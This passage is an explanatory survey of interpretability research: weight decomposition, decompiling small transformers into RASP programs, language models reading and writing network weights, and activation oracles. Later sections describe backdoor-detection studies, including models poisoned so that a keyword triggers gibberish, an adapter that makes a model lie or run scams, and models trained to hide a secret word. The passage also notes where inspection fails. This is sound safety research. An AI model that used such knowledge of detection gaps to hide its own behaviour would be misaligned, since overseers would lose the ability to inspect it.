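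Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by using rank-one pieces of single matrices, which people can group into larger components afterwards. They also trained a function to predict the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies every piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training keeps the outputs close to the original network's and pushes the importances down, so a piece keeps a high value only if the network needs it. This version succeeded on two harder toy networks where the first had struggled.

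Testing with random removals can miss serious faults. Suppose 100 pieces judged unused each shift an output by 0.1, half up and half down. At full strength they cancel, and at random strengths they typically leave a shift of about 0.3. But keeping the 50 that push up and removing the 50 that push down shifts the output by 5, and random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

The 2026 version therefore searches for the most damaging removals. It adjusts the strengths of the unimportant pieces step by step in whichever direction makes the output worse, then trains the pieces to withstand these changes. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without such a search, an adversary could find removals that made its predictions worse than random.

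But an adversary with complete freedom would make the test too strict. If a network stores many mechanisms in overlapping directions, the idle ones each add a little harmless noise, and the adversary could line up that noise as in the example. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults. They do not have a fully satisfying answer to how much resistance to the adversary is enough.

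Their other main change is a penalty that encourages simpler pieces. A rank-one piece can combine two unrelated jobs, one for inputs along its reading direction and one for inputs that point the opposite way, much like the two poles of the neurons that Cammarata studied. The penalty for a piece that the network needs n times is proportional to n log2(1 + n). Before the constant factor, this is about 4,480 for one piece needed 500 times, but about 3,990 in total for two pieces needed 250 times each, so training favors separating the two jobs.

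### The pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They divided 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, and left out the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. The model used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, with an average of 205 at each position in a text.

They then measured how well the model predicted text with different sets of pieces. The last column of this table shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text as well as each set did.

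| Pieces kept at each position | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With only the important pieces, the model typically gives the right token about 79% as much probability as before. That is a considerable loss, but the best dictionary for GPT-4 reached only about 10% on the same scale, even though it replaced only one layer. This comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size.

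The adversary did much more damage. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a lot, and the decomposition meets the third demand only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater resistance is possible.

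The full set of pieces may not be shorter than the weights either. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with the roughly 28 million weights they describe. The pieces give a shorter description only of what the model uses on one input. Even then, a separate network has to identify the important pieces. By the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, that network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the whole model.

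Many of the pieces are easy to name. One is active on "and", "or" and "but", and another on words about position in time, such as "December". To test this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several passages that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as transcoder entries trained in the usual way.

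The method also divides attention layers, which a description of neurons leaves out. In the second layer, two pieces together make the model attend to recent tokens. One helps determine where a token attends, and the other helps earlier tokens receive attention. They work across several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), so studying one head at a time would have revealed only fragments of the mechanism. When the researchers removed the first piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of those heads.

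### A comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLP blocks at once. With each method trained in its usual way, the pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. The pieces have an advantage in this comparison because their training targets the model's final output, whereas transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each block's output.

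When transcoders were also trained on the final output, the best ones beat the pieces under the conditions they were trained for, in one case raising the loss by 0.23 compared with 0.42 for the pieces. But transcoders trained together raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when each received the original model's activations rather than activations affected by earlier transcoders' errors. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original blocks don't do. The pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all conditions, which is good evidence that they are more faithful to the original model.

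The methods differ most clearly in how much they split features. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly every entry in their dictionaries. In the smaller transcoder dictionary, 57.0% of entries matched more than one entry in a dictionary eight times larger, while the corresponding figure for the pieces was 2.7%. The level of detail in transcoders and sparse autoencoders depends heavily on the chosen dictionary size, but the model itself seems to determine how finely the pieces are divided.

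### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that would still predict "her" and found a set of six. They did not test it against other removals. Four of the pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by making object pronouns more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

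The six pieces are not a complete explanation. They can produce "her" when everything else is off, but they can't override the mechanisms that favour other words. When the adversary chose which of the other pieces to keep, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set that could withstand the adversary had 150 pieces, and even with that set the probability fell to 0.443.

The same thing happened with "< u , v", which the model completes with a closing angle bracket. The set had 14 pieces when found without an adversary and 158 when found with one. Removing two of these pieces from the full model reduced the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model gave more probability to other closing symbols instead. It still represented that a symbol was open, but not which one. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits are also too small, because researchers usually test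 them with only one kind of removal.

### Editing and targeted decomposition

If the pieces are faithful, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and replaced its writing direction with the one for the letter "o". The model then tended to turn every emoticon into a surprised face. Low-rank fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers had picked an easy case, since the model has several pieces devoted to emoticons. Still, the hand edit needed no training examples of the new behaviour, and anyone can see what it changed.

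*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) presents a version that needs less compute and gave a more impressive result. It divides only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) had already applied the earlier method to isolated prompts, but the resulting pieces can be arbitrary in directions that those prompts never use. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also train on ordinary text, where one large remainder represents everything the chosen inputs don't need.

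Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its token tables. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both. They found 248 pieces involved in these completions. By removing some of them, they could erase either completion while leaving the predictions on other text almost unchanged. They then swapped the writing directions of two pairs of pieces, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The method had not trained for such swaps, and they tried no other pairs, so the success of both swaps is strong evidence that the pieces read and write what they appear to.

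In the four-layer model, they also isolated the 1,638 pieces that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from these pieces predicted CSS fairly well, but on English text it mostly predicted the word "the".

Targeted decomposition produces coarser pieces than full decomposition. In the four-layer model, the two import prompts used 77 pieces in the targeted decomposition, compared with 1,708 in the full one, partly because pieces that are always active together can merge. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that both methods may miss backup mechanisms. The methods favor using few pieces, so if a model has two ways to do something, they may keep only one. In a toy network trained to do a task twice, one method missed many of the duplicates, and Vigouroux and Sharkey found early signs of the same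 problem with CSS. If someone were trying to erase dangerous knowledge, an undetected second copy would leave that knowledge in the model.

### Larger models and what they would cost

The largest model on which the full method has succeeded so far is the 67-million-weight model, which is tiny by current standards. Dividing its weights also took a lot of computation. Using the common estimate that training takes six operations per weight per token, the figures that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that training the network that predicts importances took about twice as much computation as training the language model itself. The pieces and the adversary required further computation.

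In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried the adversarial method on one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. The judge identified the intruder among five passages 20% of the time, no better than chance. Bushnaq and colleagues say that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model, so better tuning might have improved the result.

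Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% on the same matrix, and they also applied it to a matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The method links each piece to a learned feature of the activations, so that the piece is active exactly when the feature is. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, a more direct training signal than the model's final output. It drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and withstand removals in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Cao and colleagues show that transcoders are a special case of their approach, so it gives up much of what distinguished parameter decomposition from methods based on activations.

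### Describing weights and describing computation

Suppose two pieces each add 1 to the input of a neuron that fires above 1.5. The neuron fires only when both pieces are active, so it computes "and". If its threshold were 0.5, it would compute "or". When both pieces are active, a list of the pieces in use would be the same for either threshold, so it would identify the weights involved but not how the network combines their effects.

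Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their diagrams of the "her" and bracket predictions record how strongly each piece influenced later ones on a single input, but nobody could calculate the output from such a diagram without the original model. They want a short description of the computation, and they describe the length of a description of the weights in use as only a proxy for that. They also say nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

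How much remains to be described depends on how the pieces interact at the neurons. If every active piece changed how the neurons respond to every other piece, naming the pieces individually would explain very little. There is some reason to expect less interaction than this, because unrelated mechanisms would produce wrong answers if they interfered with each other. In a first measurement, many of the strong interactions were between pieces of the same component or involved a few pieces that are active almost everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much these interactions affect the output.

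### Whether there is one right set of pieces

Braun and colleagues wrote that they were looking for a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". If a network has one true set of mechanisms, repeated runs of a good method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method from five random starting points and matched each piece with the most similar one in another run. On a scale from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction, the reading directions averaged 0.52 and the writing directions 0.48. Whole pieces averaged 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained ones. Transcoders trained in the usual way agreed much better, at 0.61 to 0.81 depending on the type.

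Some of this disagreement between runs may be harmless. A matrix that passes two numbers through unchanged can be written as the sum of one piece for each number, or as the sum of one piece for their average and one for half their difference. If the network always needs both pieces, both splits meet the four demands equally well. Different runs could then find different pieces that add up to the same component. But when Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the pieces into components, the similarity between runs was still only 0.32. They had not tuned the grouping carefully, so a better grouping might increase the similarity.

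They suspect that a large network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as many different sets of weights can solve the same task. The weights alone would then not determine a standard form even for a single network, and researchers would have to agree on a rule for choosing a decomposition.

Another option is to train networks whose weights need no decomposition. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines transformers trained so that most weights are zero, and finds that people can interpret many of the remaining weights individually. This avoids the question of whether the components come from the network or from the decomposition method, but it works only for networks trained this way.

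## Recovering programs from networks

A program sets out steps in order and shows what each step does with earlier results, whereas a list of the weight components that a network uses on one input doesn't show how their effects combine. Programs can also be short, exact and runnable, and people already know how to read them, so they are the clearest example of a compact, standard, readable form. The rules and equations in the section on distillation are simple programs, but most of them only imitate a network's outputs. Newer methods start from the weights, and have recovered programs from small transformers trained on a single task and from small networks whose weights a language model wrote directly.

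### A programming language for transformers

An ordinary programming language can express computations that a transformer can't perform, such as a loop that runs until some condition is met, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A select operation compares positions in the text and marks which ones each position should read. An aggregate operation then averages a variable over the selected positions. These two operations together correspond to an attention head. An elementwise operation computes something at each position separately, as an MLP block does.

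Two pairs of select and aggregate operations are enough to copy a list in which nothing occurs twice. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the model has copied 14 and 23 so far. The first pair tags each number with the one before it, so 6 gets the tag 23 and 9 gets the tag 6. The second pair finds the position tagged with the current number, 23, and reads the number there, which is 6. The same steps then give 9. The program works for a list of any length because none of its steps depend on the length.

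Lindner and colleagues' Tracr (2023) compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. They built it so that researchers could test interpretability tools on networks whose workings they already know. Several groups have since recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks. But those networks were certain to contain a program because they were compiled from one, and a network trained from random weights may not contain any.

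### Rewriting a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for programs in small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They use their own dialect, D-RASP, in which every program starts with two variables: the token at each position and the position's number. In D-RASP, select gives a score instead of a yes or no:

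α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Here i is the position that reads, s is a position it might read, q and k are variables, and A is a grid of numbers. Aggregate converts the scores into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted average, exactly as attention does.

To find A, the method multiplies the model's weight matrices together. In the first layer, this can produce a grid with one row and one column for each token, where each entry gives how strongly one token attends to another. A person can understand this grid because its rows and columns have names, unlike those of the original matrices. The product also doesn't depend on the model's internal coordinates. Reordering or rotating the dimensions of the lists that pass between layers would change each weight matrix but not the product, so the multiplication removes one of the trivial differences that stand in the way of a standard form.

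Layer normalisation does not fit this scheme. Before each attention and MLP block, it subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides the result by its standard deviation. Because the divisor changes with every input, no fixed grid can include it. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible effect. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing at all, a D-RASP program that computes exactly the same function as the transformer can be calculated from the weights. Baroni and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy the assumption with little loss, but it fails for some networks.

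### Sixteen million lines and three lines

The exact translation of a network into a program is usually far too long to read. Huang and colleagues trained two transformers, one with a single layer and one with four layers, to find the most frequent character in a string. Both have four attention heads per layer.

The single-layer program starts with two variables. Each head needs four select lines, one for every pairing of the two variables, and two aggregate lines. Four heads therefore take 24 lines and bring the number of variables to 10. The MLP block, split into a separate operation for each variable, adds 10 lines and 10 more variables. Another 20 lines convert the variables into scores for the possible outputs, and two more add a constant and make the prediction, for a total of 56 lines. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of select lines grows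 with the square of the number of variables. A four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines.

Most of these lines do nothing important. To find the ones that matter, the method places an adjustable gate on each connection and trains as many gates as possible to close without changing the model's predictions much. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant. Training sixteen million gates would be impractical, so the method first prunes whole connections between heads and blocks, then writes out individual lines only for what is left. Where possible, it then replaces the remaining grids and functions with named primitives from a library, such as "k == q", which selects positions where two variables are equal.

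Both programs shrink to three lines. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages over all positions equally and gives each character's share of the string. For "banana" with a marker at each end, the shares are 3/8 for a, 2/8 for n and 1/8 for b. The second line uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities. The answer is a, which has the highest score. These lines take about 100 characters, or 800 bits. The network's single layer has roughly 790,000 weights, which take over 12 million bits at 16 bits each.

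Few of the other programs are this tidy. Across all the published programs, the library's primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of MLP operations. The rest are grids of learned numbers or small pieces of neural network, which a person has to interpret from pictures. The program for sorting numbers has only a few lines, but one of them contains a grid with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, so the line count understates the length of the description.

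The recovered program for checking nested brackets still needs a lot of interpretation. It also averages over all positions, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Shares alone don't determine how many brackets are open, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is that of a single symbol. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The first exceeds the second by 1/4, the share of one symbol, so one bracket is open. An elementwise operation then determines which symbols may come next. No primitive matched this operation, so Huang and colleagues inferred its thresholds from its outputs for sample inputs. They found, for instance, that it allows another opening bracket only when fewer than four are open.

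### Which networks have a readable program

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected the networks that succeeded on the longer inputs to be the ones that could be converted into short programs. An earlier conjecture holds that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if the task has a short RASP program. A network that has learned such a program applies the same steps at any length, whereas one that relies on shortcuts specific to short inputs will fail on long ones.

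The method mostly worked on tasks where networks generalised to longer inputs, and failed on tasks where they didn't. On eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, at least one network generalised, and the method decompiled a network for all eight. On three others, no network generalised and none could be decompiled. The tests also covered 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks generalised on 14 of these, and the method decompiled networks for nine of the 14. It failed on all three languages where networks didn't generalise.

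The three algorithmic failures were parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s), binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Parity and addition have very short programs in Python, so a network can fail to yield a readable program even when its task has one. The addition network is weak evidence, though, because it got only half of the short inputs right and so had not learned to add.

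For five formal languages, the method failed even though the network generalised well. In these cases, layer normalisation did something that a constant could not replace. Theory predicts that no short program of the right kind exists for one of them. Another is nested brackets with a maximum depth of three. The method succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve, so its failure at three probably has more to do with that particular network than with the task.

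A network that gives the right answers on short inputs cannot always be decompiled. Six networks were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched these networks on short inputs alone, and succeeded for three. For the other three, a program without proper layer normalisation matched almost nothing. A network can become readable late in training. After 1,400 training steps, a network learning to copy lists was right on 99.9% of short inputs and 81% of the longest ones, but the method could not decompile it. The method could decompile the finished network, which was right on 99% of the longest inputs.

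A decompilation counts as successful if the program makes the same prediction as the network, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of test inputs. The average was about 95%. The criterion is strict in that a single difference anywhere in a long output counts as a mismatch, but it compares only the top predictions and lets a program differ from the network on up to one input in ten. Such a program is little help in ruling out behaviour that occurs once in a million cases. The pruning also tests only one kind of removal, replacing each missing part with a well-chosen constant. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a set of components can pass a lenient test of this sort while leaving out many parts that matter.

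These programs are some of the best evidence for premise 3, that networks which learned the same thing can take one form. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed, and compared the programs they recovered.

| Task | Networks decompiled, out of 10 | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 7 | 1 |
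| More 0s or more 1s | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated number | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 7 | 7 | 4 |

For the first two tasks, the networks performed the same computation in different heads or layers, and the program doesn't record which. Writing the networks as programs therefore gives a standard form for these tasks without matching neurons. For the copying tasks, several programs remain, and at least some of them use different methods. For lists with no repeated pair, for example, one program stores information about sequences of three tokens, while another uses only select and aggregate operations.

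The repeated runs also show that generalisation to long inputs is an imperfect predictor of whether a network can be decompiled. At least three networks that did not generalise could be decompiled, and on the last task in the table all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text varies too much and includes grammar and facts about the world as well as procedures. The balloon and clown examples showed the same difficulty for premise 1. They think a language model more plausibly contains small programs for particular jobs. One candidate is the program for copying a list without repeats, because researchers have found attention heads that do the same thing, called induction heads, in many large models. Nobody has yet extracted such programs from a large model with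 this method, which so far works only on GPT-2's architecture.

### Networks that a language model wrote

Language models can also be used to translate between weights and programs. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that the best models can read and write the weights of small networks as plain text. They asked GPT-6 Astra to produce a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. The network scored 517 points, while one of the same design that they trained by reinforcement learning scored 25. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, notes that the trained network was probably a weak baseline, since a better-tuned one has scored 679, though possibly under different conditions. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that trained networks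 did slightly better on a second game and much better on a third.

In the replication, Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The Turing researchers also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while the network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra was therefore working from the game's source code rather than recalling a network it had seen.

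Language models translated Astra's network back into Python. The two main translators, Astra itself and Claude Opus 5.5, could analyse the weights with code but had instructions not to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translators also agreed on how the network works. Two of its units detect the ball's direction, four compute where it will land, and the second layer steers the paddle to that spot. Their explanation matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights, which is better evidence that the translations are faithful than matching moves alone.

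The translated programs also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Opus 5.5 and two older models had also written Breakout networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and the programs translated from these networks matched them in every tested state too. Astra's units have such large weights that they are always fully on or fully off, so its program holds even for boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5's units have smaller weights and can take values in between, so exact rules describe them only on boards that can occur in a game. The "2 of 3" rule in the first section has the same limitation.

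### Compiled networks and trained networks

We can learn little about trained networks from these successes, because Astra's network began as a program. Maier describes the process as compiling a hand-designed algorithm, which doesn't require understanding weights produced by training. The order in which models gained these abilities supports this. The Turing researchers found that models could write good Python programs for these games a generation before they could write good networks. For example, Claude Opus 5's program for Breakout scored 580, but its network scored about 31.

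The weights also look different. In the Breakout network that Takehi and colleagues published, Astra left most of the weights at zero and used only six of the 32 first-layer units. Language models had written all the networks that the Turing researchers translated into Python, so the transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled are stronger evidence, even though their tasks are simpler than Breakout.

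The Turing researchers also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program to compile. Astra again had to reply without tools and had no access to the images. The three networks it wrote were right 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same design. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of 9s. A few lines of code that compare each image with the average picture of each digit get 82% right.

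Digit recognition may still have a short program, since Astra had to rely on a general idea of what digits look like, while both of the better classifiers were trained on 60,000 examples. But the result suggests that much of what a trained network has learned about digits consists of details that nobody could have written down beforehand. Many useful tasks are like this. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, mention picking out the important lines in a computer's log and ranking search results by what the user meant. They compile an English description of such a task into a small neural component instead of looking for rules.

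A program can also write weights for a language model if it takes the details from data. Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, had a language model write a program that converts the statistics of 31.8 billion tokens of text into tables. The tables make up over 97% of the finished model's stored data, and training sets only the remaining 103 million weights. The program and the text together therefore describe most of the model exactly. But the text is enormous, and the trained weights are as hard to read as those of any other network.

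### Reading weights that came from training

Researchers have tried for years to train networks that read other networks. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) reports that much of this work predicts how a network was trained or how well it performs, which falls far short of describing what it computes. Takehi and colleagues tested whether Astra, a general-purpose language model, could do better. They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a trained network as text and asked which game the network played. Astra named the right game for all four networks tested. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 were right in all 12 attempts, and their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled.

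Each network's input is a 10-by-10 grid, with separate input layers labelled for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to measure how strongly each cell affects the network's first layer, and plotted the result. In the Breakout plot, the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, and in the Pac-Man plot, the maze is visible. A person who saw these plots without labels could probably name most of the games.

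The Turing researchers explain that the pictures arise because the weights for a cell keep their small starting values if an object never appears there during training. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where things appeared, and someone can read that record without learning how the network decides what to do.

To separate the two, they trained networks on three games of their own. In every attempt, Astra recovered the layout. It even found that a network with little training on a version of Whac-A-Mole used only six of the nine holes, which it could not have guessed from knowing the game. It mostly missed the rules:

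| Game | What Astra found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes, some with something dangerous | The player hits a mole by staying put, not by stepping on it |
| An asteroid falls onto a spaceship | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards | The spaceship fires the hazards |
| A shooter moves along the middle row | The single row, and in one attempt of three that "up" and "down" fire shots | A missed shot comes back from the other side |

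Astra can sometimes go further, as it did in one of three attempts at the shooter game. It reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because their weights are strong but the player never leaves its row. However, it was only 64% confident in this answer, and its answers in the other two attempts were wrong.

One experiment is harder to explain as Astra reading the input layer. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a trained network with about 172,000 weights that steered a simulated car, along with a recording of the car failing to get over an obstacle, as it always did. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights without using any tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. As Maier points out, the measurement is solid, but it covers only one edit to one network. Astra may also have added a new behaviour without understanding much of the old one.

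The most widely discussed result concerns a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after Astra edited 0.016% of its weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Astra did not read these weights as text, but wrote Python programs to analyse them and could run the model on practice problems. The model had been getting stuck in loops, and Astra found and reduced a direction in its activations associated with looping. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique. The result is useful and fits the earlier observation that someone can edit a model with only a partial description of it, but it doesn't show that Astra understood how the model does mathematics.

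The Turing researchers also tried finding hidden behaviour from the weights alone, the use that matters most for safety. They trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a certain keyword would make them write gibberish. Astra could open the models' files but not run any code.

- When the poison had been mixed in throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts.
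- When the poison came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck.
- It also picked out an adapter that made a model lie or run scams in 23 of 32 attempts, but did no better than chance when the bad behaviour depended on a trigger.

In these tests, it never found a trigger or described what the model would do. Even in its perfect run of 10, its explanation was wrong. It detected that some rare tokens had been trained, which is unusual, and took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. An inspector would have learned that something was odd about the model but would have looked for the wrong trigger.

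These abilities are improving quickly, so the failures may not last. The same researchers report that models from late 2025 could barely read weights. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) relays tests by Lex Toumbourou in which Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5. Small models, however, are less reliable than early reports suggested. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model got the right game on all three finished attempts, each of which took about an hour. The Turing researchers found that the same model was right in 38% of 132 attempts.

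### Whether a machine's reading counts

Even if a language model can read a network's weights, they are not a readable form by the test in the first section, because a person still can't use them to make predictions. Asking a machine about every case is no better than running the network and looking at the output. The Python program that a machine translated from the Breakout network is readable, because a person can use it to work out by hand where the paddle will go and can see that the bricks make no difference.

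People don't seem to need to follow how the machine arrived at the translation, as long as they can check the result. Willison calls the laptop model's reasoning "almost incomprehensible", and the gates that Huang and colleagues train are no easier to follow, but people also rely on compilers without tracing each step. Checking is much easier when the answer is a program, because anyone can run it alongside the network and count the disagreements. Astra's answer for the asteroid game, "this network plays Frogger", can't be run, and neither can its guess about the poisoned model's trigger.

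Running the program and the network side by side won't reveal a rule that the translator missed if that rule never comes up in the tests. A second translator helps only if it makes different mistakes. The only complete check is a proof that the program and the network agree on every input. Such a proof looks feasible for a network like Astra's, which has a handful of units that are always fully on or off. It would be much harder for trained networks, because their units take every value in between, and Thrun's method for proving rules often gave no answer for large networks.

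## Natural language, formal notation and forms between them

A program is a good way to write down a procedure, but a language model has also learned facts, associations and shades of meaning, which a program can store only as large tables. People could instead describe the network in English, list what it knows as formal statements, or use a form between the two.

### What a label leaves out

English descriptions are often too vague for a reader to predict what a network will do. Someone who knew only the label of the Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied would expect it not to respond to a report of a tornado in Kansas. They would be wrong whenever the neuron's rare tornado mode is active. The label also doesn't specify whether the neuron responds to Denver, to the part of the Colorado River that runs through Arizona, or to the Spanish word *colorado*, which means red. A longer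 label could settle these cases, but it would need a clause for every exception and a number for every strength of response. A large model has over a million neurons, so descriptions this precise would soon become too long.

A label can also fail when the text changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first used a model to label neurons that a label can score highly even if it describes something that usually occurs with what the neuron detects, rather than what it detects. If all the mountains in the test passages are in Colorado, the label "Colorado" gets a perfect score for a neuron that detects mountains, but fails on a passage about the Alps.

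English has the advantage that people can already read it. It can also state almost anything roughly, including conditions, exceptions and doubts, whereas a dictionary of features can only combine the entries it has. Rough statements are enough for someone who just wants to know where to look next.

### Asking about a model's activations

Language models write fluent English, so researchers have tried training them to describe what happens inside other models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after an early layer the method adds one recorded activation at each placeholder:

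h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own list of numbers at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the method shrinks v to length 10 before adding it to h. The oracle then learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a movie review was positive or which words came before the recorded activation.

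One test used models that output hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right for open models, although those models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly. Some of the facts may not have been present in the activations.

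A describer's right answer doesn't always come from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested describers on simple facts, such as a country's currency. A trained describer of Llama 3's activations was right 64% of the time, but so was an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the original text. For another model, Ministral, the copy with the text scored 68% and the describer 61%. When the describer had learned facts that the model it was describing had not, it often gave those facts in its answers. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word never appears in the text.

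*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this habit of answering from reconstructed text as a major difficulty, alongside false answers and vague ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites an earlier study in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also looks for a way to tell when an oracle is right. Its four oracles named a model's secret word in 17% to 65% of cases, and asking them how confident they were was useless. For a model that was hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the researchers asked the same question 20 times, the most common answer came up 75% of the time when it was right and 10% of the time when it was wrong. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the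 concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

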